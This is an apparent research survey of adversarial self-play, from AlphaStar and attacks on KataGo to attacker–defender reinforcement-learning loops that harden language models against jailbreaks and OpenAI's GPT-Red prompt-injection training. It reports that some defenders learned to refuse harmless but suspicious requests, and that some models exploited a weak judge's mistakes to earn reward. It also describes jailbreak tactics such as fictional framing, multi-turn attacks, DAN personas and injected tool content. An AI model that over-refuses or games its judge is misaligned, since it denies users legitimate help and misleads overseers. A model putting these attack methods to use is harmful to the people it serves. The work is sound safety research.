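Cycling was a serious problem in StarCraft II, a strategy game in which each style of play has a counter. DeepMind's AlphaStar, published in 2019, dealt with it by training a league of players in different roles. The main agents, which were meant to become strong all-round players, trained against themselves and against frozen versions of every player in the league. They played more games against the opponents that were more likely to beat them. One formula DeepMind used to weight opponents was (1 − p)², where p is the main agent's chance of winning. If the agent beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.81, so about three quarters of the games are against the hardest one.

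The other players were exploiters, trained to find weaknesses. Main exploiters trained only against the main agents, and losing to other players didn't matter. League exploiters trained against the whole league to find weaknesses that many players shared. Frozen copies of successful exploiters joined the league, so the main agents had to keep beating them. DeepMind regularly reset the main exploiters to their starting weights, which made them look for new weaknesses instead of refining old attacks. Unlike a hall of fame, which only stores past winners, a league also trains specialists to find weaknesses that those winners missed.

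AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players, but a high rating doesn't show that a player can't be exploited. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more direct test on players of another two-sided game. The researchers froze each trained player, trained a new opponent against it until the opponent stopped improving, and measured exploitability by the opponent's success rate. Players from league training and PSRO, a related method that keeps a population of strategies, were generally harder to exploit than one trained without a learning opponent. However, the new opponent eventually beat every one of them more than half the time, and none was close to an equilibrium.

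### Beating superhuman Go programs

The best evidence that a very strong system can also have an exploitable equilibrium comes from Go. KataGo, an open-source program trained much like AlphaZero, plays far better than any human when it can search enough positions before each move. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers against a frozen copy of it. The attackers could see how KataGo's network evaluated any position, but not its weights. The attackers started from random weights and played progressively stronger versions of KataGo, because losing every game would have left them no gradient to learn from.

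The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues then blocked this method and trained another attacker. The new one got KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captured the ring, a method called the cyclic attack. It won even when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move.

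These attackers beat KataGo and KataGo beats professionals, yet human amateurs can beat the attackers, so the pattern of wins is intransitive. Wang and colleagues point out that this is hard to reconcile with the spinning-top picture of Go, in which results should become mostly transitive near the highest level of skill. KataGo had become very good against players like itself without learning to punish a strategy that no strong player would use.

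Many of the same researchers then tried to repair the weakness. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already added cyclic positions to its self-play training, so they attacked the resulting versions. They also ran a loop in which an attacker and KataGo took turns improving for nine rounds. Finally, they trained a new program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board more directly than KataGo's convolutional network. New attackers beat all three:

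| Program under attack | Attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| | Cyclic | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo with early passing blocked | Cyclic | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| KataGo trained on cyclic positions, December 2023 | New cyclic variant | 4,096 | 65% |
| | New cyclic variant | 65,536 | 27% |
| | "Gift" attack, not cyclic | 512 | 91% |
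| KataGo trained on more such positions, May 2024 | New cyclic variant | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of the loop | The loop's last attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| | Attacker from outside the loop | 512 | 81% |
| | Attacker from outside the loop | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic variant | 65,536 | 78% |

The 97.3% figure comes from *Adversarial policies in Go* and the 27% figure from *Beyond the Board*, both of which are the project's own pages. The win rates are comparable only if the search budget is taken into account. KataGo is already superhuman when it searches 512 positions per move, but some attacks that work at that level fail when it searches more positions.

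The nine-round experiment is especially relevant because it was an attacker–defender loop. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. In a full cross-time test at the end, Tseng and colleagues found that both attackers and defenders could usually beat opponents from all earlier rounds. Diao and colleagues found the same arms-race pattern in language models. But the arms race in the nine-round experiment had covered only some of the ways to attack. An attacker trained separately, with no access to the intermediate defenders, beat the final defender 81% of the time at 512 positions per move. Its training took less than 5% of the computation used to train the defender.

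The loop also made some defenders look more robust than they were. The attackers from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did relatively poorly against the defenders of their own rounds. But the attacker from round 9 beat all of those defenders, even when they searched deeply, so Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck. A developer who stopped at round 5 would have wrongly thought that the defender was robust.

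The defences did make KataGo harder to beat. Before its repair, KataGo lost almost every game when searching 4,096 positions per move. After the nine rounds, the outside attacker won only 4% of games against the same amount of search, and further training no longer helped the attacker. Defending against a known attack also took relatively little computation. In the loop, the attacker's training used 18 times as much as the defender's, which suggests that finding enough varied attacks is the harder part.

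In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer attributes the weakness to the rarity of ring-shaped groups in self-play. The network gets little practice with them, and what it learns about ordinary groups doesn't carry over well enough. Rings also vary in size, number of stones and what lies inside them, so there are a vast number of variants. An attacker needs only one that works and has no reason to look for others, so each round of a loop may repair one variant and leave the rest. The vision transformer's failure supports this account because it rules out the convolutional network as the sole cause.

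Later work has reduced the problem. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined convolutional and transformer layers, which cut an attacking program's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91% and made their program stronger in ordinary play. Tseng and colleagues' results show why such figures need to be checked with attackers trained against the new network. KataGo's training run switched to transformers in August 2026, and these networks are stronger and more efficient than the old ones, but greater strength did not protect earlier versions from attack.

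People can exploit this kind of weakness too. Ke Jie, a Chinese Go professional with eight world titles, said in August 2026 that humans can now beat the best Go programs by deliberately playing chaotic, weak-looking moves, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). His livestream remark isn't a controlled test, but it is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that human experts can reproduce the cyclic attack.

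Another human win has less bearing on the question. In July 2026 the South Korean champion Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo by two games to one. He started each game with a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, as 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reported. 서울신문's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) attributes his win to avoiding fights and securing territory, which is an ordinary way to protect a lead in Go rather than an exploit.

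### Word games, poker and self-set problems

Researchers can check whether self-play builds general ability by training a language model on a game and then testing it on unrelated tasks. This was not possible with Go programs, which can only play Go. Three projects have tried it with language models, and all three report gains.

*Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (2024), known as SPAG, used a game called Adversarial Taboo. An attacker knows a secret word and tries to make a defender say it without realising, while the defender tries to work out the word from the conversation. The model first learned by imitating games played by GPT-4, then played both roles itself and trained on the results. Its scores on a broad range of reasoning tests rose, and kept rising with further rounds of self-play. Of the three projects' games, this one is the most like red-teaming,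 since the attacker wins by manipulating what another model says. However, the defender cannot win by keeping quiet, because it has to name the word.

*SPIRAL* (2025) used tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker, with one model again playing both sides. Kuhn poker uses three cards, of which each player gets one. A typical decision looks like this:

- Both players put in one chip, and the opponent bets another.
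- Calling costs one chip and could win the three already in the pot.
- If the caller holds the middle card, it wins only if the opponent is bluffing.
- Calling therefore pays if the chance of a bluff is above 25%.

Playing poker well requires a model to consider cases separately and calculate expected values, which are also useful skills in mathematics. After training on Kuhn poker alone, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba improved by 8.6% on mathematics tests and 8.4% on tests of general reasoning. The same model improved less when trained to copy 25,000 expert games, so exposure to good play doesn't fully explain the gain. But the gain may not have come from skills learned in poker. The model had not been trained to follow instructions, and almost any reinforcement learning can teach such a model to set out its reasoning and end with an answer that the test can score.

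In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model acts as its own opponent by inventing programming problems and then trying to solve them. It may have to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. The system runs the code to check that each problem is valid and each answer is correct, so nobody has to supply problems or solutions.

The problem-setter's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, or 0 if the solver always fails. A problem solved once in eight attempts gives a reward of 0.875, and one solved four times gives 0.5. This rule has the same purpose as Cartlidge and Bullock's reduced virulence.

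A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for coding gained about 10 points on average across coding and mathematics tests. Its mathematics score rose by about 15 points although it had practised only on code, which shows transfer between subjects. Larger models gained more. However, the contest itself may explain only part of the gains, because results fell only slightly when the researchers trained the model to solve problems but not to set them.

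### Does training create the ability or draw it out?

A higher test score doesn't necessarily mean that a model has learned anything new. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Math, a model specialised in mathematics. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, rose by 29.1 percentage points when they rewarded correct answers, 24.1 points when they rewarded wrong answers, and 21.4 points when they gave rewards at random.

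Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model could not have learned any from them. Shao and colleagues found that training made it reason more often by writing out computer code, a habit it already had. The share of answers containing code rose from 65% to over 90%. Llama and OLMo models, which lacked this habit, often gained nothing from the same training.

One reply is that the test was compromised. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math, given the first 60% of a MATH-500 question, could often reproduce the rest word for word, which suggests that the questions were in its original training data. The researchers repeated the experiment with three kinds of bad reward: a coin flip, a reward for every wrong answer, and a reward for matching the model's own most common wrong answer. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards led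 to steady improvement, which supports the case that accurate feedback produces real learning.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traced the gains to layers that switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. But it counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A question the model had learned to solve, rather than memorised, would also meet that definition, so this is weaker evidence of memorisation than the comparison with fresh problems.

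Contamination may not be the whole explanation either. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) examined how random rewards could still have an effect when Qwen2.5-Math was trained on data that, as far as the researchers could tell, it had not seen before. Rewards decided by a coin flip give no answer an advantage on average, so training should not favour any answer. But GRPO limits how far one update can change the probability of each word. The researchers argue that this limit, called clipping, makes the model more consistent in what it already tends to do, which raises the score if its usual answer is right. They add that greater consistency cannot replace informative rewards, because it can also fix a model on a poor answer. Using new training data also does not settle whether the model had seen the test questions.

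*SPIRAL* and *Absolute Zero* mostly used Qwen models, so the objection could apply to their largest gains. But both also reported improvements on Llama models, although the gain in *Absolute Zero* was only about three points, and SPAG did not use Qwen at all. A quirk of one model family therefore cannot explain all the gains. A more decisive test would repeat the self-play with winners chosen at random, then compare the resulting models with those trained on real games, using problems written after the models' original training. If the models trained on real games did better, the difference would have to come from the competition.

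Training that draws out a model's dormant skills still matters for safety, because it makes the model more capable in practice. But how far a loop could go depends on whether self-play draws out existing skills or builds new ones. If it only makes existing skills more reliable, the gains should level off once the model uses them consistently. If it builds new skills, each round could make further skills possible in the next, as happened for six stages in hide-and-seek.

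### What is different about red-teaming

Training on Kuhn poker seems to have helped with mathematics because both involve calculating and working through cases. A red-teaming attacker has a narrower goal, which is to make another model misbehave. It can often do that by rewording or disguising a request, which has more in common with persuasion than with mathematics. It is therefore more plausible that red-teaming would improve a model's ability to deceive than its general reasoning, though the results on games don't establish either.

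The reward in a jailbreak loop also comes from a different source. The rules of poker determine who wins, and *Absolute Zero* runs code to check its answers, but a jailbreak loop usually depends on a judge model. An attacker that exploits the judge's mistakes learns about that judge rather than anything more general. When one side exploited the simulation in hide-and-seek, the other side at least had to adapt, but a defender may have no way to respond to a judge's mistake.

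The defender can also often win by refusing, an option that no game player has. In Kuhn poker, for example, a player that always folds loses its chips, so it has to learn to play. If the two amounts h and f in Liu and colleagues' reward are both 1, the defender earns 2 for refusing a harmful request or safely answering a harmless one, and 0 for refusing a harmless one. When only 10% of requests are harmless, a defender that refuses everything gets 90% of the highest possible reward without reasoning about any of them. When half are harmless, it gets only 50%, so it has much more to gain from learning to tell the two kinds apart.

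These differences are smallest when the defender is an agent, because a program can often check the result and the agent still has to finish the user's task. Such a loop is closer to hide-and-seek than one that only exchanges prompts and refusals, so it is more likely to produce wider gains in capability.

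## Controlled experiments that train language models as attacker and defender

Self-play on games has raised language models' scores on unrelated tests, but red-teaming rewards narrower skills. Several research groups have trained small open models in attacker–defender loops and added comparison runs that each leave out one ingredient. These comparisons help show how much of a safety gain comes from an opponent that learns, and whether general ability also grows. The most informative loops are Self-RedTeam by Liu and colleagues, AdvGame by Paulus and colleagues, and AdvGRPO by Bullwinkel and colleagues.

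### Self-RedTeam: one model, two roles

Self-RedTeam starts from 26,000 plain requests, half harmful and half harmless. A language model acting as the attacker rewrites half of each kind, disguising the harmful requests and making the harmless ones look suspicious. The same model then acts as the defender and answers both the rewritten and the unchanged requests. In both roles, it first writes out reasoning that is hidden from the opponent.

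WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter judge model, labels whether the prompt was harmful, whether the response was harmful and whether it was a refusal. These labels determine the harm and refusal rewards, h and f, described in the section on game theory. The extra reward for faithful rewrites keeps the mix of harmful and harmless requests balanced.

One set of weights thus receives opposite rewards from the same exchange, so the algorithm compares each result only with others from the same role, attacker or defender. Liu and colleagues found this step critical. To preserve the model's conversational ability, some of their runs also mix in 30,000 supervised examples, which train it to reproduce answers it gave to harmless prompts before the loop began.

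They trained five models: Alibaba's Qwen2.5 at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, Meta's Llama 3.1 at 8 billion, and a version of that Llama model modified to stop it refusing requests. For comparison, they trained an attacker against a frozen defender, and a defender on a fixed set of requests.

### How much a learning attacker adds to safety

WildJailbreak includes harmful requests disguised with tactics from real users' conversations. HarmBench's adversarial set contains attacks that other methods generated in advance. The table gives the share of attacks from each set that succeeded. Both kinds of training included the supervised examples.

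| Model | Test | Before training | Defender trained alone | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | WildJailbreak | 86.6% | 65.5% | 53.9% |
| | HarmBench | 26.5% | 19.3% | 17.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | WildJailbreak | 86.4% | 56.6% | 48.9% |
| | HarmBench | 27.8% | 15.9% | 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| | HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | WildJailbreak | 67.5% | 25.9% | 21.4% |
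| | HarmBench | 25.9% | 13.7% | 14.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B without refusals | WildJailbreak | 99.1% | 43.2% | 24.0% |
| | HarmBench | 65.4% | 26.0% | 22.1% |

Self-play made every model safer. But training the defender alone achieved 64% to 90% of self-play's improvement on WildJailbreak, and on HarmBench it did slightly better than self-play for two of the five models. Small gaps in these results are also weak evidence, because the WildJailbreak score had a standard deviation of about 8 points across eight checkpoints of the Llama model without refusals.

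The defenders trained alone had no attacker to disguise the requests they trained on. Self-play may therefore have helped simply by supplying disguised requests, whether or not the attacker was improving. Testing this would require an attacker that rewrites requests but does not improve.

Paulus and colleagues ran that comparison with AdvGame, in which the attacker and defender are separate models. Their fixed attacker learned to write in the correct format but got no reward for successful attacks. They also tried a judge that gives scores instead of AdvGame's usual choice between two responses, and they tried training without averaging. Averaging means that a moving average of each model's recent weights, instead of the latest weights, produces the attacks and responses used in training. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

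| Version | HarmBench attacks | WildJailbreak attacks | DAN attacks | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% | 55.5 |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 61.3 |
| With a fixed attacker | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% | 61.8 |
| With a judge that gives scores | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% | 56.3 |
| Without averaging | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% | 60.6 |

(DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", is a family of jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a persona without rules.)

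Training against a fixed attacker produced 53 of the 61 percentage points of improvement on WildJailbreak, 21 of 26 on DAN and nearly all of the improvement on HarmBench. A learning attacker made the defender safer still, and on WildJailbreak it halved the attacks that still succeeded. But the choice of judge and the averaging mattered more than whether the attacker learned.

The benefit of averaging is consistent with the game V = xy, where the players' average position converges even though their latest positions keep circling. But averaging does not always help. When Paulus and colleagues trained a version of AdvGame with GRPO, averaging raised the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 22.3% to 55.6%.

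The judges also produced misleading training curves. Both models earned higher rewards from the judge that gave scores, but the defender trained with it was less safe. Replacing the 32-billion-parameter judge with a 7-billion-parameter one also raised rewards. Paulus and colleagues suspect that the models were exploiting the weaker judge's mistakes.

Liu and colleagues have better evidence that Self-RedTeam's gains do not depend on one judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen3Guard instead of WildGuard as the judge, and the resulting defender still scored as safer than the original model when evaluated with WildGuard. The attack success rate against it on WildJailbreak was 44.1%, compared with 48.9% for the defender trained with WildGuard.

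### Safe in training, vulnerable outside

By the end of Self-RedTeam's training, the defender responded harmlessly to its own attacker nearly 100% of the time. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that training was approaching the safe equilibrium described in their theorem, but it could equally mean that the attacker no longer had a gradient to learn from.

Attackers from outside the loop had much more success. X-Teaming spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation, with one model planning the attack and another carrying it out. Its success rate against Qwen2.5-14B fell only from 76% to 66%, or from 38 to 33 of the 50 harmful behaviours tested, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rate fell from 88% to 80% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 88% to 62% for the smallest.

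Self-RedTeam trains on single exchanges, so its defender never practises resisting an attack that builds up over a conversation. The defender did better against PAIR, in which an attacking model repeatedly refines a single prompt. PAIR's success rate against the 14-billion-parameter model fell from 21.8% to 10.8%. The loop seems to protect best against attacks similar to those it uses in training.

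AdvGame's results show the same limit. Training Qwen2.5-7B with AdvGame cut the success rate of PAIR attacks from 45.0% to 7.2%, but that of GCG attacks only from 61.6% to 25.3%. GCG uses the defender's weights to search for strings of text, which are often unreadable. AdvGame keeps its attacker close to ordinary language, so its defender had no practice with unreadable strings.

Training in the loop can leave a model vulnerable even to readable attacks. When Paulus and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with AdvGame, the attack success rate fell from 58.6% to 6.4% on WildJailbreak, but only from 49.3% to 42.0% on DAN. The WildJailbreak result somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because AdvGame takes its training requests from another part of the same collection. Two defences that don't use a language model as attacker kept DAN's success rate at 1% or less on a closely related Llama model.

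Some of the added safety came from refusing more. AdvGame's Llama defender complied with 69.9% of WildJailbreak's harmless but suspicious-looking requests, down from 98.8%, while its Qwen defender fell only from 100% to 94.4%. Paulus and colleagues attribute Llama's larger drop to its weaker attacker, which probably produced too few convincing harmless requests for the defender to train on. If an attacker in these loops is good at disguising harmful requests but poor at writing harmless ones that look suspicious, the defender learns to refuse both.

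They also tested Lifelong Safety Alignment, an earlier loop that trains its attacker and defender in turn. The defender let through 0.1% of WildJailbreak's harmful requests but complied with only 11.2% of the harmless ones. The defender scored 4.4 on Arena-Hard, compared with 20.7 and 22.1 for two other defences built on the same model.

### Keeping the attacker competitive

AdvGRPO first trains the attacker alone. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that without this step, the defender dominated because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering new ones.

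After the head start, the two models alternate every 10 steps for up to 500 steps. Half of the defender's training requests are harmful and half are harmless. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, scores the results.

AdvGRPO puts the attacker's rewards for harmful responses and for good prompts on a common scale within each group before combining them. If the algorithm added the raw rewards instead, whichever varied more would dominate the comparison between attempts.

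To see which of these features matter, Bullwinkel and colleagues removed them one at a time and trained each version three times. The table gives the average attack success rate and the standard deviation across runs:

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.9% ± 1.2 | 21.8% ± 5.4 | 22.9% ± 5.8 |
| No head start for the attacker | 7.1% ± 1.5 | 32.1% ± 16.9 | 29.4% ± 6.0 |
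| Rewards added without rescaling | 5.9% ± 5.0 | 30.4% ± 14.9 | 27.3% ± 4.3 |
| Switching sides at every step | 6.0% ± 1.8 | 22.9% ± 6.6 | 28.2% ± 5.9 |

The full method was safest on all three tests, but three runs are too few to be sure of most of these differences. Without the head start, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 10 points more often on average, but the standard error of that difference is about as large. The effect on reliability may be clearer, since results on WildJailbreak varied about three times as much without the head start or the rescaling.

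A stronger attacker also seemed to produce a safer defender. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 31.7% of the time against the defender trained with a 7-billion-parameter attacker, and 21.2% of the time against the one trained with a 14-billion-parameter attacker. However, the second defender was also more cautious, complying with 88.8% of the harmless requests compared with 95.6% for the first. Each figure comes from a single run.

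It is tempting to rank the three loops, since all of them trained Qwen2.5-7B as a defender. Bullwinkel and colleagues do so, using figures for Self-RedTeam and AdvGame from Paulus and colleagues' paper. But the research groups disagree even about the model before training:

| Measured by | HarmBench attacks | WildJailbreak attacks | DAN attacks | Compliance on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 27.8% | 86.4% | 39.0% | 94.8% |
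| Paulus and colleagues | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% | 82.4% |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 95.6% |

On XSTest, which measures how often a model answers harmless questions that sound dangerous, AdvGRPO's defender scored 95.6% and AdvGame's scored 81.2%. Each score is within about a point of where that defender started, so nearly all of the gap comes from how the groups measured compliance. On WildJailbreak, AdvGame cut its rate of successful attacks by 88% from its starting point, to 8.5%, and AdvGRPO cut its rate by 75%, to 21.2%. AdvGame probably did better, though by less than the final rates suggest.

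### Narrow attackers

A defender can learn only about the attacks its attacker tries, so variety matters. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o classify about 250 attacks from each of two attackers, one trained alone and one trained through self-play, using a published list of 35 tactics. The attacker trained alone used one tactic, embedding the request in a detailed narrative, in 86.3% of its attacks. No tactic accounted for more than 30% of the self-play attacker's attacks.

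The effective number of tactics, 2^H, measures how widely an attacker's attempts are spread across tactics, where H is the entropy of the distribution in bits. An attacker that used four tactics equally often would have an effective number of 4. The effective number was 1.9 for the attacker trained alone and 4.6 for the self-play attacker.

This is good evidence that a defender that keeps adapting prevents the worst mode collapse. But the self-play attacker was still narrow, with five of the 35 tactics accounting for 99% of its attacks. Its attacks were also only about 4% more varied in meaning than before training, so self-play mostly preserved variety that training an attacker alone would have destroyed.

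Liu and colleagues also argue that the attacks were new because the original model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts a text, was 8.62 on its own attacks and 24.74 on those of the trained attacker. This evidence is less convincing than the classification by tactic, because a model generally predicts its own writing well and almost any change in style would raise the perplexity.

Bullwinkel and colleagues studied collapse in attackers trained against a frozen GPT-4.1. Their attacker came to rely almost entirely on fictional framings. Rewarding it for less predictable wording made the attacks somewhat more varied but cut the success rate from 83.9% to 73.4%. The new variety was mostly superficial, since the attacker still placed each request in a harmless fictional or professional setting. A second technique, which kept the randomness of the wording stable, barely changed either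 variety or the success rate.

GRPO rewards whichever framing works most reliably, and varying individual words doesn't change that. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest rewarding unfamiliar strategies instead, as DACE does. They also think the narrow range of attacks in training may explain why 24.0% of DAN attacks still succeeded against their jointly trained defender.

### Did attack skill grow?

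These narrow attackers were effective. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen attacker, allowed several turns of conversation, raised its success rate against GPT-4.1 on HarmBench from 60% to 91%. It also succeeded 82% to 89% of the time against three models from Microsoft, Meta and Google that it had not trained against. Because these attackers trained against a frozen target, the results show that reinforcement learning can build attack skills that transfer to other models, but not that a loop is necessary.

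The training also did more than remove the attacker's reluctance. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a version of the same Qwen model that had been trained in another way not to refuse, and it succeeded only 55% of the time. Reluctance mattered more for a newer Qwen model that reasons before answering. Early in training, this model often identified the task as adversarial and held back, but its success rate rose from 0.5% to 71.0%.

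In Self-RedTeam, attack skill and safety training share the same weights, so each can affect the other. The Llama model refused to write 25.3% of the attacks it was asked for, so its tendency to refuse as a defender had carried over to its role as an attacker. The Qwen models refused about 0.1% or less.

Paulus and colleagues use separate models partly to keep the defender from learning attack skills. Liu and colleagues recommend instructing the model not to comply with requests that resemble the attacker's template, monitoring its inputs and outputs with classifiers, and restricting access to the trained models. These measures would reduce misuse but would not remove the attack skill from the model's weights.

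### Did general ability grow?

Self-RedTeam is also a useful test of wider escalation because the same model attacks and defends. If learning to attack improved the model's general ability, the gain should also appear when it defends.

AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a stronger reference model, with an adjustment for length. "Supervised" means that training included the 30,000 extra examples:

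| Model | Before training | Defender alone | Self-play | Self-play without private reasoning | Defender alone, supervised | Self-play, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 21.1 | 13.3 | 14.3 | 19.1 | 22.0 | 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.4 | 22.9 | 20.7 | 31.7 | 35.6 | 34.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36.9 | 22.5 | 21.0 | 37.7 | 35.5 | 38.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.7 | 21.9 | 17.7 | 23.3 | 22.6 | 21.4 |
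| Llama-3.1-8B without refusals | 19.2 | 10.0 | 10.5 | 13.7 | 14.6 | 16.3 |

Self-play alone reduced the 14-billion-parameter model's score from 36.9 to 21.0. Training the defender alone lowered the score by a similar amount, so the contest does not seem to be the main cause. Self-play without private reasoning barely lowered it, which suggests that something about training these models to reason in the required format made them worse at ordinary conversation.

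With the supervised examples, the same model reached 38.1, slightly above where it started. The fair comparison for judging escalation is with the defender that trained alone on the same examples, which self-play beat by 2.6 points. Across all five models, however, self-play's average advantage over that control was only 0.3 points, and it did worse for three of them. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 24.7 to 21.4 even with the supervised examples.

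Scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. On MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 78.9% before and after self-play, with or without the supervised examples. On GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions, its score rose from 35.9% to 36.2% with those examples, a difference of about one question. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 31.5% to 28.6% on GPQA, and its control fell to 29.3%.

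The ability to follow precise instructions got worse. On IFEval, where a program checks requirements such as length and format, the 14-billion-parameter model satisfied 80.4% of prompts before training. After self-play it satisfied 69.1%, or 74.3% with the supervised examples. The controls scored 68.5% and 74.6%, so the learning attacker did not cause this loss either.

AdvGame produced the largest apparent gain in helpfulness. Its Qwen defender rose from 55.5 to 61.3 on Arena-Hard, and its Llama defender from 33.6 to 41.0. The Qwen defender trained against a fixed attacker reached 61.8, so Qwen's gain did not require the attacker to train as well.

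The judge is a more likely source. On harmless requests, the judge, a model with 32 billion parameters, chose the response that complied better, so the smaller defender was learning from a larger model's preferences. When the judge scored responses instead of choosing between them, the defender reached only 56.3. Similarly, in Diao and colleagues' SEAS experiment, a control improved on Arena-Hard as much as the defender did.

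Other scores show no sign of a gain. AdvGame's Qwen defender fell from 68.1% to 64.5% on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, and its Llama defender stayed level. AdvGRPO's defenders stayed within a point of their starting scores on tests of knowledge, truthfulness and school science. No comparison in these experiments shows a consistent rise in general ability that is absent from the control.

One possible reason is that a contest should improve reasoning only if reasoning helps a player win, and in these loops it often didn't. Without the supervised examples, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was about as safe when trained without private reasoning as with it. In AdvGame, results were slightly better when the attacker did not reason first. Llama was an exception. It complied with 85.2% of harmless but suspicious-looking requests with private reasoning, but only 52.8% without it. Reasoning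 may help more with telling similar requests apart than with refusing harmful ones.

### Agents that attack and patch software

An attacker is more likely to develop broader offensive skill when it has to break into software. In *RvB*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) set up a contest of this kind between two agents, both running on Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. One attacked a pharmacy-management website with 10 known flaws and reported how it got in. The other used the reports to find and patch the faulty code, and then the attacker tried again, for up to five rounds.

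By the fifth round, the defence rate was 90% and the website still worked. In a comparison run where the agents cooperated instead of competing, patches broke the service in up to 60% of cases. Being attacked again after each patch seems to have led to more careful repairs. However, the test used one application with 10 flaws, so each flaw changes the defence rate by 10 percentage points. A flaw also counts as defended whenever the attack fails and the service works, even if the attack failed for a reason other than the patch.

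Huang and colleagues say the attacker also improved, because its successful exploits rose from five to seven. But this is a running total, so it can rise even if the attacker gets no better. Neither agent's weights changed, and both started each round afresh. As in Digital Red Queen, the progress accumulated outside the models, in this case in the patched code.

The same study ran a second contest between a jailbreaking agent and a filter that gained new rules after each round. Over four rounds, the filter went from stopping none of the latest attacks to stopping 45%, and the average number of attempts needed for a successful attack rose from 1.5 to 11.1. Later filters also did better against every earlier set of attacks. This doesn't show that trained defenders would retain earlier defenses equally well, because adding rules is less likely to erase them than retraining a model's weights.

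### Small models and short runs

A Self-RedTeam run takes 200 steps and about two to four hours on four processors. AdvGame could run for up to 1,000 steps or 48 hours on 16 processors of the same type, using up to 48 times as much computation as a four-hour Self-RedTeam run. This extra computation may explain some of AdvGame's advantage. Neither loop ran long enough to rule out slow cycling.

Longer training might not have helped. Bullwinkel and colleagues chose the version of their defender from when the attacker's success levelled off, because by then neither side was improving. They expected that further training would only fit the defender more closely to a narrow set of attacks. Researchers would have to keep the loop from stalling before they could test whether a longer one escalates.

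The tests of general ability also leave out the models and skills where escalation is most likely. AdvGame and AdvGRPO report scores for the defenders but not for the separate attackers, which were more likely to develop new skills. The tests cover knowledge, reasoning, conversation and instruction-following, but not hacking or deceiving people. A much larger model could also respond differently to the same loop. If training mainly draws out abilities a model already has, a model with 7 billion parameters may have few dangerous ones to draw out.

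## GPT-Red and other red-teaming loops at AI companies

The reinforcement-learning loops compared above trained models of up to 14 billion parameters for hours or days. OpenAI's GPT-Red, announced on 15 July 2026, started from the company's best model at the time and is the largest safety training run any developer has documented. This makes it the best available test of whether patterns seen in small models hold at commercial scale. But OpenAI designed, ran and graded almost all the tests, and it published fewer comparison runs than the academic groups did.

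OpenAI had trained attacker models before GPT-Red. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described using reinforcement learning to find prompt injections that worked on Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with a built-in agent, so that the company could fix the weaknesses. GPT-Red extended the approach from one product to many of the tasks on which OpenAI trains its models.

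### How OpenAI trained the attacker

GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5's weights. Its opponents included OpenAI's most robust earlier models, up to GPT-5.5 itself, and defenders that trained alongside it.

Most of the scenarios came from tasks OpenAI already used to teach ordinary skills, such as searching the web, handling e-mail and calendars, or editing code. The training program pauses the defender just before it reads outside content, such as a search result, and lets the attacker rewrite one marked part of that content. The defender then continues its task. OpenAI can easily produce varied scenarios this way, and can turn any tasks it adds for new skills into attack scenarios too.

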